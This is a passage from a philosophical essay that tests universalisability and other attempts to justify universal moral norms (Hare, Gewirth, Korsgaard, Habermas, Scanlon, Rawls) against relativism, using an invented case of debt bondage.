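The lender who holds the farmer may have no debts himself, but the visitor can still ask whether he is willing to say, "If my harvests fail and I cannot repay a loan, let someone take me away for nine years." If he is not, he cannot say that creditors ought to do this to people like the farmer. He may object that his own case is different, because his family has always owned grain and the farmer's has not. Hare would reply that the lender can count this difference as relevant only if he would still count it when it went against him, so he would have to accept bondage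 for himself if he had been born into the farmer's family.

This argument is more promising than Kant's because it applies to a code that everybody follows, but it does less than the visitor needs. The code *lets* creditors hold their debtors, so the lender does not have to say that he ought to do so. Hare admits that B can escape the argument by calling imprisonment morally indifferent. If the lender says the same of bondage, the visitor can answer that he must also agree that nobody would wrong him by holding him in it. That may embarrass a lender who would be outraged if it happened, but it does not prove that he is acting wrongly.

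Lemasters also describes an objection by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to the idea that consistency of this kind is a matter of logic. A pacifist may say that he ought not to fight in a war, but that he cannot condemn responsible people who do. He seems to be making a moral judgement, and he may have moral reasons for refusing to set rules for others. MacIntyre adds that we may blame people for moral inconsistency but do not find what they say meaningless. He thinks the demand that everyone be judged by the same standard is a liberal political ideal that liberals have built into their use of the word "morality". If he is right, the visitor is relying on a norm after all, and the creditors can ask what makes it binding on them.

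Meilaender (1980), in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me*, makes the narrower objection that many judgements about how to live need not apply to everyone in the same position, though some basic duties are the same for everyone. A man who cannot swim may see a child drowning in the sea and think, "I ought to give it a try," without believing that every non-swimmer ought to do the same. The creditors would gain little from this objection, because a duty not to enslave people is probably a basic duty.

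### How to state relativism universally

Even if logic requires moral judgements to be universalisable, a relativist can meet that requirement with the principle "Everyone ought to follow the code of their own society." More exactly, for every person *x* and every act, *x* ought to do the act if and only if the code of *x*'s society requires it of *x*.

This principle mentions no particular person or society. If two people are alike in all their general features, including the kind of code their societies have, then their codes require the same acts of them. The principle therefore implies that either both of them ought to do a given act or neither ought to, which is all that universalisability demands.

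Yet the principle implies that people in the bondage society ought not to help a runaway debtor, while people in the visitor's country have no such duty. Only the first group lives under a code that forbids helping runaways. This is a general difference, since any society could have such a code. The requirement rules out rules that refer to the bondage society by name, but it allows a rule that describes the society.

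Lemasters reports that the twentieth-century philosopher Don Locke made a similar point about individuals, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in wartime France who has to choose between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. The student may say that he ought to join, but that anyone else in his situation who sincerely believes he ought to stay with his mother ought to stay. This position applies to everyone while treating each person's sincere belief as a relevant difference. Locke concludes that universalisability comes close to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different.

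The principle about following one's own society's code expresses agent relativism. Appraiser relativism, which uses the standards of the person judging, is at least as easy to reconcile with universalisability. The visitor holds that nobody anywhere may keep a debtor in bondage, and the creditors hold that any creditor anywhere may do so. Both judgements are universal and each side can apply its own consistently, so a relativist can say that each judgement is true relative to the code of those who make it.

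Hare can still challenge someone who proposes the moral principle "Everyone ought to follow the code of their own society" by asking whether they would accept being held in bondage for debt in one society and being burned as a heretic in another. Few people would accept both. The principle would also bind societies that had never agreed to it, which conflicts with the claim that moral norms hold only by agreement.

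Harman avoids both difficulties, because his relativism concerns only what moral sentences mean and he does not hold this principle. Hare would object that such sentences no longer guide action, but one could reply here too with Velleman's comparison with street directions.

### Mackie's three stages

J. L. Mackie distinguished three stages of universalisation in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He believed that there are no objective values and that people wrongly assume there are when they make ordinary moral judgements. He still thought people could reason about how to live together.

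At the first stage, people ignore which particular individuals are involved. In Meilaender's summary, an ascetic who forbids himself some indulgence must condemn it in others too. But a strong man may recommend ruthless competition in which the fittest survive, as long as he recommends it for everybody. The bondage code passes this stage, and so does the principle that everyone ought to follow their own society's code.

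The next stage requires people to put themselves in the other person's place. They must be prepared to keep applying a rule however their abilities, resources and social position change, even if the change could never happen. The strong man has to ask whether he would accept ruthless competition if he were weak, and the lender has to ask whether he would accept bondage if he had no seed. Hare's 1963 argument works this way. But people keep their own values when they imagine themselves in the other person's place. A lender who despises anyone who does not pay his debts might consider the farmer's nine years of labour and decide that, in that position, he would want to work off every measure of corn he owed.

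At the third stage, people also take on the other person's tastes and ideals. The lender must consider bondage as the farmer sees it, including the farmer's belief that a man's liberty matters more than a debt. Since people's ideals conflict, there may be no rule that everyone can fully endorse. Mackie therefore looks for principles that represent "an acceptable compromise between the different actual points of view", in a passage quoted in *J.L. Mackie's Shmoral Realism* (2016). For example, the lender and the farmer might agree on repayment from a share of future harvests.

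This last stage gives the visitor the strongest grounds for objecting to the bondage code, but it does not simply vindicate the visitor, because the creditors' ideals also count in the compromise. In a society where more people cared about strict payment of debts, the fairest compromise might be harsher to debtors than the one the visitor would choose.

It is also the hardest stage to present as a matter of logic. Meilaender thinks only the rule against treating people differently because of who they are could plausibly be part of the logic of moral language, and that even this is questionable. He considers the demand to take on other people's ideals a substantive moral position, perhaps useful for political compromise but possibly unsatisfactory as a basis for morality.

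Mackie himself saw part of this difficulty. He thought a belief in objective values gives people some reason to put themselves in another person's place. If a difference between two people seems relevant only from one side, it is hard to maintain that it is objectively relevant. But the same belief gives people no reason to take on ideals they reject. Someone who is sure that his own ideals are objectively valid will probably think he has an excellent reason to ignore rival ones.

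*J.L. Mackie's Shmoral Realism* interprets the third stage as a proposal for reforming moral language. Physicists kept using the word "atom" after they discovered that atoms have parts, and people could likewise keep using moral words after they stop believing in objective values. They would then use them to look for good compromises. The proposal may be attractive, but people would have to adopt it. The creditors have not, and they can ask why they should.

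### The fanatic

Some people would pass Hare's 1963 test and still imprison their debtors. Suppose B thinks debtors deserve a hard time, and is so committed to this ideal that he says, "Yes, let C put me into prison too." Hare called such a person a fanatic. He thought many people who talk like this would change their minds if they really imagined being the debtor, but accepted that his argument could not defeat someone who did not change his mind.

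In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close this gap with a stronger account of what it is to imagine being somebody else. In one of his examples, a driver must move another person's bicycle to park. He wants to move it, but the owner would rather he did not. Hare argues that if the driver is fully aware of how strongly the owner feels, he will have an equally strong preference that, if he were the owner, the bicycle should stay where it is. The conflict between two people then becomes a conflict between two of the driver's own preferences, which he settles like any other, by acting on the stronger one.

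When more people are involved, the person judging does the same for each of them and adds up the preferences on each side. The result is a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences overall. Hare treats ideals, such as the fanatic's belief that debtors should suffer, like any other preference, and he considers it a kind of egoism to let them outweigh preferences that are stronger or more widespread.

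Some invented figures show how this applies to bondage. Suppose the lender's wish to keep the farmer has a strength of 4, and the farmer's wish to go home has a strength of 9. Even if a fanatical ideal doubles the lender's figure to 8, the lender ought to let the farmer go. But suppose thirty neighbours also mildly prefer bondage, each with a strength of 0.3, because they think it keeps loans cheap. Together they add 9 to the lender's original 4, so the total in favour of bondage is 13 and the farmer has to stay, even though the lender is not a fanatic.

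Mackie (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, objected to utilitarianism for this sort of reason. He argued that adding up people's preferences does not respect them as separate persons, and he proposed a theory based on individual rights, including a right to liberty. Hare (1984), in a reply with the same title, found it "rather mysterious" that people who believe in a right to equal concern should object to giving equal interests equal weight. This is a fair point about equality, but it does not help the farmer, whose interests were given equal weight and were outweighed.

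In any case, the logic of "ought" probably does not require giving everyone's preferences equal weight. Gale accepts Hare's account of moral language for the sake of argument, but replies that universalisability requires only that we treat like cases alike. For example, the rule "Count a creditor's preferences twice" names no particular person, and the lender can apply it consistently in every case.

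Hare would say that the lender cannot accept this rule once he imagines himself as the debtor, with the debtor's preferences. He thinks that, because of what "I" means, anyone who supposes "if I were Napoleon" is already prescribing that Napoleon's wishes be satisfied in that case, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls this solution elegant and audacious, but asks how logic could dictate anyone's attitude to a situation if it were a real possibility. I may know exactly how much Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo and still hope that, if I were Napoleon, I would lose.

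The later argument may therefore fail against the fanatic too. In *Richard M. Hare*, Baron (2023) contrasts two people who accept a rule that could hurt them. One supports compulsory vaccination, knowing that the vaccine seriously harms a few people and that he may be among them. This is sensible, because from most people's positions the benefits outweigh the risk. The other wants heretics burned even if he becomes a heretic, although nobody would gain from it. Hare thought that this man had failed to imagine the heretic's situation vividly enough. Baron replies that the man could apparently imagine it and just disregard the preferences he would have in that situation.

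A creditor who defends the bondage code by arguing that poor farmers would get no loans without it and would starve reasons like the supporter of vaccination. The visitor would have to show that he is wrong about loans. A creditor who thinks that defaulters simply deserve to suffer is closer to the fanatic.

Hare expected true fanatics to be rare, and they may be rare among people whose societies disagree about debt. But where a code has been settled for generations, people, including debtors, may grow up believing that anyone who fails to repay a loan deserves bondage. The farmer might dread the nine years and still think that the lender ought to hold him. If so, a lender who takes on all the farmer's preferences will find that some of them favour bondage. Hare's argument is likely to be weakest where a convention has most shaped what people believe.

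### Refusing to say "ought"

The lender, B, can avoid the argument by not making a moral judgement. If he says only "I will put A into prison", without claiming that he ought to, Hare concedes that there may be nothing to say to him. Hare thought this limitation had to be accepted if people were to remain free, since no set of facts can force anyone to accept an "ought".

A lender who takes this way out can no longer tell the farmer that he ought to stay, or tell the neighbours that they ought not to shelter him. He also cannot use moral language only when it suits him. If he condemns others for what he does himself, Hare will ask what principle distinguishes the cases.

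One lender might accept these losses, but it is hard to see how a whole society could. The bondage code exists partly because people demand that others follow it and reproach anyone who helps a debtor escape. If nobody made such demands, people would follow the code almost entirely because they were forced to.

The creditors could instead say that sheltering a runaway is "not done here", and mean only that people here will not put up with it. They would then be demanding obedience without claiming that anyone in their position ought to do the same, so the visitor could not accuse them of contradicting themselves. The visitor would need a reason why they should use "ought" as Hare does. Alan Gewirth and Jürgen Habermas each tried to supply one. Gewirth argued that people commit themselves to universal norms by acting, and Habermas that they do so by arguing with one another.

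## Deriving universal norms from action and from argument

Even someone who stops saying "ought" can hardly avoid acting. Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thought that acting already commits a person to a universal morality. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim certain rights and must grant the same rights to everyone else who acts for purposes. Gewirth held that people who refuse contradict themselves, whatever their society has agreed on. If he was right, the regress of justification ends at a norm that no agent can consistently reject.

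### Gewirth's derivation

Gewirth does not argue that the lender has rights because he is an agent, which would be an attempt to get a norm from a fact. He argues that the lender must *think* he has rights, given other judgements that he makes simply by acting. Pomona College's *Gewirth’s Argument* (2021), a handout for an ethics course, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* set out the argument in slightly different ways. Its main steps, as the lender would put them, are:

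1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
8. So all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

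"Good" in step 2 means only that the purpose is, by the agent's own standards, worth achieving. A burglar thinks his burglary good in this sense. A person has freedom when he controls what he does by his own informed and unforced choice. Well-being covers the abilities and resources that people need to succeed in what they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth divides it into three levels. Basic well-being includes life, health and food. "Nonsubtractive" well-being is whatever keeps a person's capacity to act from shrinking, such as not suffering theft or broken promises. "Additive" well-being is whatever expands that capacity, such as education and income.

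Through step 6, the lender's claim is prudential, meaning it rests on his own needs. It becomes moral only when he extends it to others. Step 7 rules out the claim that he has the right because he owns grain. On that view, he would have to admit that losing his grain would mean losing the right. But without grain he would still be an agent, and would still have to claim the right.

Hare's argument failed against a fanatic who was willing to suffer for his ideal. Gewirth's argument is harder for the fanatic to reject, because he needs some freedom to pursue any ideal, including the strict payment of debts.

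Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency: "Act in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" as well as your own. Recipients are the people whom an action affects, and generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being. The argument shows only that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights. According to the encyclopedia, this limit makes no practical difference, since nobody could have a better reason to respect a principle than being unable to reject it consistently.

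### From needing something to having a right to it

Critics have objected most often to the move from "I must have these things" to "I have a right to them". Gewirth defends it against the philosopher Martin Golding in an appendix to *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, where he tries to derive a contradiction from denying the right. Suppose the lender denies that he has a right to freedom. Then he must deny that other people ought to leave his freedom alone, so he must accept that they may take it away, and therefore that he may be without it. This contradicts his earlier claim that he *must* have it.

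Golding replied that these statements do not conflict, because the "must" is not normative and the "may" expresses moral permission. Gewirth answered that both words are normative and refer to the agent's own needs.

This does not seem to remove the difficulty. If two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will hold only one, each must have it to live. Yet each can fight for the plank while thinking that the other does nothing wrong by reaching for it. From "I must have the plank", a sailor can conclude what he has to do, but not what the other sailor ought to do. Gewirth distinguishes prescribing *to* other people from prescribing *for* them, and says that someone who claims a prudential right need not assume that others will accept the claim. But this makes the right very weak. When the other sailor makes the same demand, the first must admit that it has the same basis as his own, but not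 that he ought to comply.

Golding also suggested that an amoralist might never speak of rights, and so would neither claim nor deny them. Gewirth had considered this objection, and replied that if an amoralist's life is in danger and only one act will save him, he will accept that he ought to do it. He must then accept, Gewirth argued, that he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that other people ought not to stop him. An amoralist could agree that he ought to save himself, and even that he ought to keep himself free to do so. But the last step again moves from his needs to other people's duties, so the reply relies on the kind of inference it is supposed to defend.

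Gewirth is more convincing than Golding on another point. Golding thought that amoralists could claim rights only after they had agreed on rules for working together. Gewirth pointed out that slaves have claimed rights against their masters, and black South Africans against the defenders of apartheid, without any such agreement, and the people they addressed understood them.

MacIntyre made a related objection in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that nobody can claim a right unless their society already has some rules about entitlement, just as nobody can pay by cheque where there is no money. Gewirth's examples do not quite answer this, because masters and slaves lived in societies that recognised some people's rights. A philosophy professor recalls in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* first finding MacIntyre's criticism convincing, then deciding that MacIntyre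 had attacked a position Gewirth did not hold. Even if that is so, MacIntyre's simpler point that needing something is different from having a right to it does not depend on any view about the history of rights.

### Beyleveld's defence

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, who has spent most of his career defending the argument, presents it in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* through an agent called Agnes. He starts from the principle that if Agnes wants something and needs certain means to get it, she ought to pursue those means or give up what she wants. Usually she can give it up. But some conditions, such as life and freedom, help her achieve any aim, so she would still need them if she changed her aims. She therefore ought to defend them against interference she does not want.

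Beyleveld then argues that this already amounts to claiming a right. Suppose Agnes decides to be impartial and lets Brian's need for freedom govern her conduct as her own does. She must now defend Brian's freedom unless he is willing to lose it, which means granting him a right. But she has only taken the same attitude to Brian that she already had to herself, so her attitude to herself must already have been a claim to a right.

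The argument is ingenious, but I suspect few sceptics would accept it. Agnes's attitude to her own needs guides what she does for herself. Once she is impartial, Brian's needs place a requirement on someone other than Brian, and a right is a requirement that one person's interests place on someone else. Her decision to be impartial may have added this requirement rather than revealed it.

To reach rights for everyone, Beyleveld needs the further assumption that each agent must accept what *every* agent is committed to. Without it, each agent might only have to defend his own freedom, as two shipwrecked sailors must each try to get a plank that can hold only one. Beyleveld argues that Agnes has her commitments only because she is an agent, so she cannot hold that being an agent supports her claim and deny that it supports Brian's. A sceptic can agree that being an agent has the same consequence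 for both of them, but say it is that each must look after themselves.

Beyleveld also offers a more modest argument for people who already accept that everyone should be treated impartially. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. People who sincerely accept this must also grant everyone the means they need to exercise any right. This argument is much easier to defend, but the visitor cannot use it against creditors who have never accepted equal rights. Gewirth avoided such arguments because they cannot bind everybody.

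### What the computer checked

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller, logicians at the Freie Universität Berlin, have translated Gewirth's argument into formal logic using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2018) first proved a weak version, in which every agent must accept "I have a right to freedom and well-being". In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which every agent must accept that all agents have this right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can verify the proof in less than a second.

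The conclusion therefore follows from their premises. But the logicians had to add premises to the ones that Gewirth stated, and they explain these in the commented proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*. In ordinary language, the main assumptions that they added or had to spell out are:

- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent.
- If something is possible, and is good for an agent as a matter of definition, then it ought to be so.
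- Every agent can have freedom and well-being, and every agent can lack them.
- If something ought to be so, then it ought to be possible.
- Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is impossible in the actual circumstances.

The disputed step depends mainly on the assumption about goodness. In the logicians' formal language, things are good *for* a particular agent, but "ought" is not relative to anyone. The assumption allows the proof to move from "freedom is necessarily good for the farmer" to "the farmer ought to have freedom". It also applies to every agent, whoever is speaking. A lender who accepts it has therefore already accepted that the farmer's necessary goods ought to exist, not only that the farmer has reason to want them. Someone who doubts that needs create rights will doubt this premise for the same reason. The logicians describe it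 as the weakest unstated premise they could find that makes the proof work.

The assumption about interference also has a strange consequence. If a drought makes it impossible for the farmer to be well, then, by this definition, some person is interfering with his well-being. The proof uses the definition to get from "it ought to be possible for me to have freedom and well-being" to "nobody ought to interfere with my having them". When they tried a weaker form of the assumption, they could neither prove nor disprove the argument.

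Their software also found a small model in which all the assumptions are true, so the assumptions do not contradict each other, though they could still be false. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that a computer can reason with a complex ethical theory, partly because such reasoning might be useful in autonomous machines. They say they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory or compare it with others.

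### Gewirth's principle and the farmer

If the creditors did accept Gewirth's principle, they would have to give up the bondage code as it stands. The farmer loses control over his own life for nine years and becomes, in effect, someone else's tool. The lender also has a complaint, because a broken promise to repay him reduces his well-being. But when rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whatever is more necessary for action. The farmer needs his liberty for almost everything he does, while the lender can manage without one measure of seed corn. So the lender may ask for repayment, perhaps from later harvests, but may not hold the farmer in bondage.

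Gewirth's principle also provides a reply if the creditors say that nobody would lend to poor farmers without bondage. It requires people to help others obtain freedom and well-being when those others cannot do so alone and the helpers would suffer no comparable loss. Families with full barns therefore owe something to a farmer who is about to starve, whether or not they profit from helping him.

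The principle's implications are less clear for a farmer who understood the terms, had other offers, and freely agreed to bondage. Beyleveld holds that agents can release other people from the duties that protect them. Perhaps the farmer did this when he shook hands. Or perhaps he must still be willing when the lender comes for him, in which case he can withdraw his consent at any time. To decide between these answers, we have to know when an agreement binds someone who has changed his mind, which is what the farmer first asked the lender.

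### Korsgaard's regress of reflection

In *The Sources of Normativity*, based on lectures she gave in 1992, Korsgaard begins with what it takes to have a reason at all. She thinks that other animals act on their desires without questioning them, but that human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Suppose the lender wants the farmer's labour and asks whether wanting it is a reason to take it. He may answer that the labour would keep his barns full. But then he can ask whether full barns are a reason, and so on, until something ends his reflection.

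Following Kant, Korsgaard looks for the answer in the will itself. A free will cannot take its law from outside, but without some law it would have no reason to choose one thing over another. This law only has to be a law, and she takes the categorical imperative to require just that. She admits that this does not settle whom the law has to cover. A person might treat each passing desire as a reason, or consider only his own interests over his whole life, or only those of his family or nation. She uses the term "moral law" only for a law that covers all rational beings.

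People's choice among these laws depends on what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". Most people have several, such as being someone's friend, a follower of a religion or a member of a profession, and each gives them obligations by ruling some acts out. For example, we can say "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" without using "ought". Korsgaard concedes that "an element of relativism" remains at this stage, since a man who values himself above all as an upholder of the bondage code would have an obligation to uphold it.

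Korsgaard then asks why people need practical identities. The lender could stop thinking of himself as a creditor, or leave his religion. But he would still need some conception of himself that gives him reasons, because a reflective being without reasons could not act. He has this need because he is human, not because he is a creditor. So if any of his particular identities matter, his humanity must matter too. In a passage that Philosophy News quotes, she concludes that "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all".

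G. A. Cohen, who replied to the lectures, objected that on Korsgaard's account, a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour seems to be obliged to do terrible things. Korsgaard accepted that he has a kind of obligation to keep the code, but thought that if he reflected far enough, he would find that he ought to give up his identity as a Mafioso because it conflicts with the value of humanity. Her reply therefore depends on whether reflection leads him to value other people's humanity as well as his own.

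To get from one to the other, she argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If the farmer asks, "How would you like it if someone did this to you?", the lender cannot hear the question as mere noise, because he understands that the farmer is giving him a reason. That seems true, but people can understand a reason without sharing it, as a chess player does when she sees why her opponent wants to take her queen. Korsgaard's later *Valuing Our Humanity* puts the point in terms of goodness. When people treat what is good for them as good absolutely, and so worthy of rational pursuit, they express the value that they necessarily place on themselves. A lender who thinks that his own good is good absolutely will struggle to explain why the farmer's is not. But he could instead think of his own good as good only for him.

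Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, uses a similar argument to repair Hare's theory. Creditors can escape a requirement that comes only from the meaning of "ought" by refusing to use the word as Hare does, but they could not escape it so easily if it came from their nature as agents.

### Not caring about being an agent

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, rejects the idea that norms can come from what it takes to be an agent. Suppose Korsgaard shows that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity. Someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, who behaves much as agents do but doesn't value humanity. The rules of chess specify how to play chess, but they don't give anyone a reason to play it instead of another game with the same pieces. Similarly, Enoch argues, people would need a reason to be agents, and what it takes to be an agent cannot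 supply that reason, so the regress would continue.

Some philosophers reply that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents, since even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is something an agent does. Enoch objects that someone who could never leave a chess game might still have no reason to try to win it.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a better reply, arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent. Similarly, hunger gives the farmer a reason to eat, though he has no reason to be hungry. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have greatly overestimated the force of Enoch's objection because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

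In any case, the lender does not have to be a shmagent. He likes being an agent and values his own freedom very much, but he denies that this commits him to valuing the farmer's freedom. For the visitor, this denial is the more serious problem for both Gewirth and Korsgaard.

### Norms that arguers accept

Two people who argue about bondage have more in common than two agents who get in each other's way. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas hoped that this common ground would provide what was missing. Apel developed the idea partly in reply to Hans Albert, who had revived Agrippa's trilemma in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968). Albert called it the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He argued that any attempt to justify a belief conclusively leads to an endless series, a circle or a dogma, and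 concluded that we should stop looking for foundations that are certain and test our beliefs by criticism.

Apel answered that the trilemma applies only to justification by deduction, in which one claim is derived from another. He thought that anyone who argues has to make some assumptions, which they cannot deny without contradicting what they are doing and cannot deduce without already assuming them. Someone who says "I am not saying anything" contradicts himself in this way, because he is saying something. According to Apel, anyone who argues has accepted that participants should be truthful, treat one another as equals, and let reasons decide instead of threats. A sceptic who argues against these norms relies on them, and so does Albert when he recommends criticism.

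This identifies a kind of stopping point that Albert's three options leave out. But even if arguing has requirements, philosophers can be wrong about what they are. For instance, a lawyer may argue for a client she believes is guilty, and it is not obvious that she has failed to argue. Habermas agreed that any list of these norms is open to correction, and he gave up Apel's claim to have found an ultimate foundation.

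### Habermas's principle (U)

In a 1983 essay on what he calls discourse ethics, Habermas borrows a set of rules for discussion from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, anyone who can speak and act may take part, question any claim, make any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Nobody may use coercion to prevent others from doing so. Habermas thinks that people who argue seriously must assume that their discussion comes close enough to meeting these conditions.

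He holds that anyone who accepts such rules and knows what it is to justify a norm has implicitly accepted a principle of universalisation, which he calls (U). Under (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the expected consequences and side effects of its general observance for the satisfaction of each person's interests. They must also prefer these effects to those of the known alternatives.

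The lender could apply Kant's and Hare's tests on his own, by imagining a universal law or putting himself in the farmer's place. (U) requires everyone affected to discuss the norm together, because Habermas thinks that people cannot be trusted to judge other people's interests by themselves. Everyone affected must accept the norm, not just a majority. (U) is a rule for testing norms, so it supplies no norm about debts or anything else until people apply it.

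(U) probably does not follow from the rules of argument. The rules govern who may speak and what they may do in a discussion, but they do not require a norm to be acceptable to everyone. A utilitarian could invite the farmer, the lender and thirty neighbours to speak, listen to them all without threatening anybody, and conclude that the neighbours' small gains from cheap loans add up to more than the farmer's loss. She would have kept to the rules of argument but rejected (U). To show that she is mistaken, Habermas needs a further premise, that justifying a norm means justifying it to each person it affects. That premise may be true, but it is a large part of (U).

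Habermas never published a full derivation. William Rehg tried to supply one in *Insight and Solidarity* (1994) but had to add further premises. Habermas later said he had reached (U) by "abduction", meaning that it was a promising hypothesis and not the conclusion of a proof. Seyla Benhabib argued that the rules already contain strong norms of universal respect, which come from a modern outlook and not from the bare practice of argument. Her criticism matters here because people have often argued carefully within closed groups. The creditors can debate interest rates among themselves for hours without thinking that a debtor should be allowed to join in.

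Habermas could answer that the creditors are trying to find out whether the code is *right*, and can't be confident that it is if they have refused to hear people who may have good objections. This gives them a strong reason to listen to the farmer, but no reason to treat his refusal as decisive.

### Outside the argument

Even if the lender treats the farmer as an equal during a discussion, he may not have to do so afterwards. He could let the farmer speak freely at the market, answer every point politely, and take him away the next morning without breaking any rule of argument. If he had told the farmer in advance that arguing could make no difference, we might doubt that they had really argued. But he may have listened with an open mind and remained unconvinced.

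Habermas saw this problem. He criticised attempts, including Apel's, to derive moral norms for action directly from the rules of argument, since people might drop those rules as soon as they stop arguing. In his own view, the rules support (U), and people then use (U) to determine which norms of action are valid. This two-step approach is sensible, but it depends entirely on the derivation of (U) from the rules, which seems incomplete.

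The lender might also refuse to argue. Habermas replies that nobody can avoid argument for long, because people live by making claims to one another that they may have to defend. He says that someone who withdrew from this entirely would end up isolated, with severe damage to his mental life. But the lender does not have to withdraw entirely. Like many masters before him, he can give reasons to his wife, his friends and other creditors, and give orders to his debtors.

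### The bondage code under (U)

Suppose the creditors accept (U) anyway, and everyone in the country meets to discuss the rule "A lender may hold a debtor until he has worked off the debt". They have to consider the farmers and their children as well as the lenders and the neighbours. They expect the rule to keep loans cheap, and to lead to some farmers being held for years after a drought. They also know that lenders could instead take a share of later harvests, or that the fund that compensates people for floods could cover failed crops. The farmer would certainly prefer these alternatives, and if he refuses the rule for that reason, it is not valid.

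This gives the visitor a clear criticism of the code, but the lender can use (U) too. If he earns more under the present rule, he may refuse a rule that forbids bondage. In that case neither rule is valid. Habermas thinks people whose interests conflict in this way may have to bargain for a compromise, and that the bargaining must be fair. But then we need to know what makes the bargaining fair, which was also the difficulty with Harman's bargain between rich and poor.

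The visitor can plausibly say that the lender *could* accept the end of bondage, since he loses only some profit, while the farmer could not accept nine years of forced labour. However, "could accept" here means something like "has no good enough reason to refuse", and (U) provides no way to decide which reasons are good enough. The farmer may also be willing to accept the code because he grew up believing that defaulters deserve it. Habermas excludes coercion within a person's mind as well as threats from others, but someone still has to decide whether the farmer's belief comes from coercion or is simply his opinion.

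### Scanlon and reasonable rejection

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon puts this judgement about reasons at the centre of his theory. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody seeking informed, unforced general agreement could reasonably reject. Like (U), this requires a principle to be justifiable to each person. But it requires no actual discussion, and the test is what people could reasonably reject rather than what they could accept. As Scanlon had explained in an earlier essay, a very self-sacrificing person might reasonably accept a great burden for the sake of others, although she could also reasonably reject it.

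To apply the test, we compare the objections individuals could make to each principle. Under Hare's later theory, the mild preferences of thirty neighbours could help outweigh the farmer's wish to go home. Scanlon would not add the neighbours' objections together. The farmer can reasonably reject the code because his objection to it is stronger than any other individual's objection to abolishing it.

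Some critics think we can't apply the word "reasonably" without assuming what the test is supposed to show. If we say that the farmer may reject bondage because bondage is wrong, we cannot also say that bondage is wrong because he may reject it. Scanlon avoids this simple circle because the farmer's objection is that he would lose his freedom, his home and his choice of work, which he can state without saying that anyone has wronged him.

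The word does bring in a norm in another way, as Scanlon's example of water rights shows. One landowner controls most of the water in a district, and the neighbours propose that everybody should have at least a minimum supply. He can probably get away with refusing, so refusing may be *rational*. Scanlon thinks it would still be *unreasonable*, given the aim of finding principles that others who share this aim could not reject. The families who held all the grain in the famine were in the landowner's position. If they do not want to justify themselves to the farmers, Scanlon can say that they are missing something of great value, a relationship in which people recognise one another's reasons. He does not accuse them of contradicting themselves, as Gewirth would.

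The creditors may also accept the aim but weigh the objections differently. They might think a lender's claim to what he is owed matters more than a debtor's liberty. Scanlon believes they would be wrong, because he thinks some truths about reasons do not depend on what a society accepts. He has no proof that would force them to agree, and he defends such judgements by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together.

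## Reflective equilibrium: justifying norms by mutual adjustment

Hare, Gewirth and Habermas each looked for a starting point that the creditors could not reject. Reflective equilibrium, the method Scanlon relies on, starts instead from what people already believe about right and wrong, including any mistaken beliefs. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

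### From logic to justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955, in a book about logic. We usually justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, but then something has to justify the rules. Goodman answered that good rules are those that fit the inferences we accept. We change a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. For example, a gambler who has seen red come up five times may feel that black is due, but give up this inference on seeing that it conflicts with probability theory. Goodman admitted that his account was circular but considered the circle virtuous.

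Rawls had already tried something similar in ethics. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls 1951) begins with "competent moral judges", people of at least normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, keep an open mind, allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls wants to test principles by seeing whether competent judges apply them, so he does not define competence by the principles a judge accepts. He also rejects any definition by race or class, so the creditors could not count only grain-owning families as competent.

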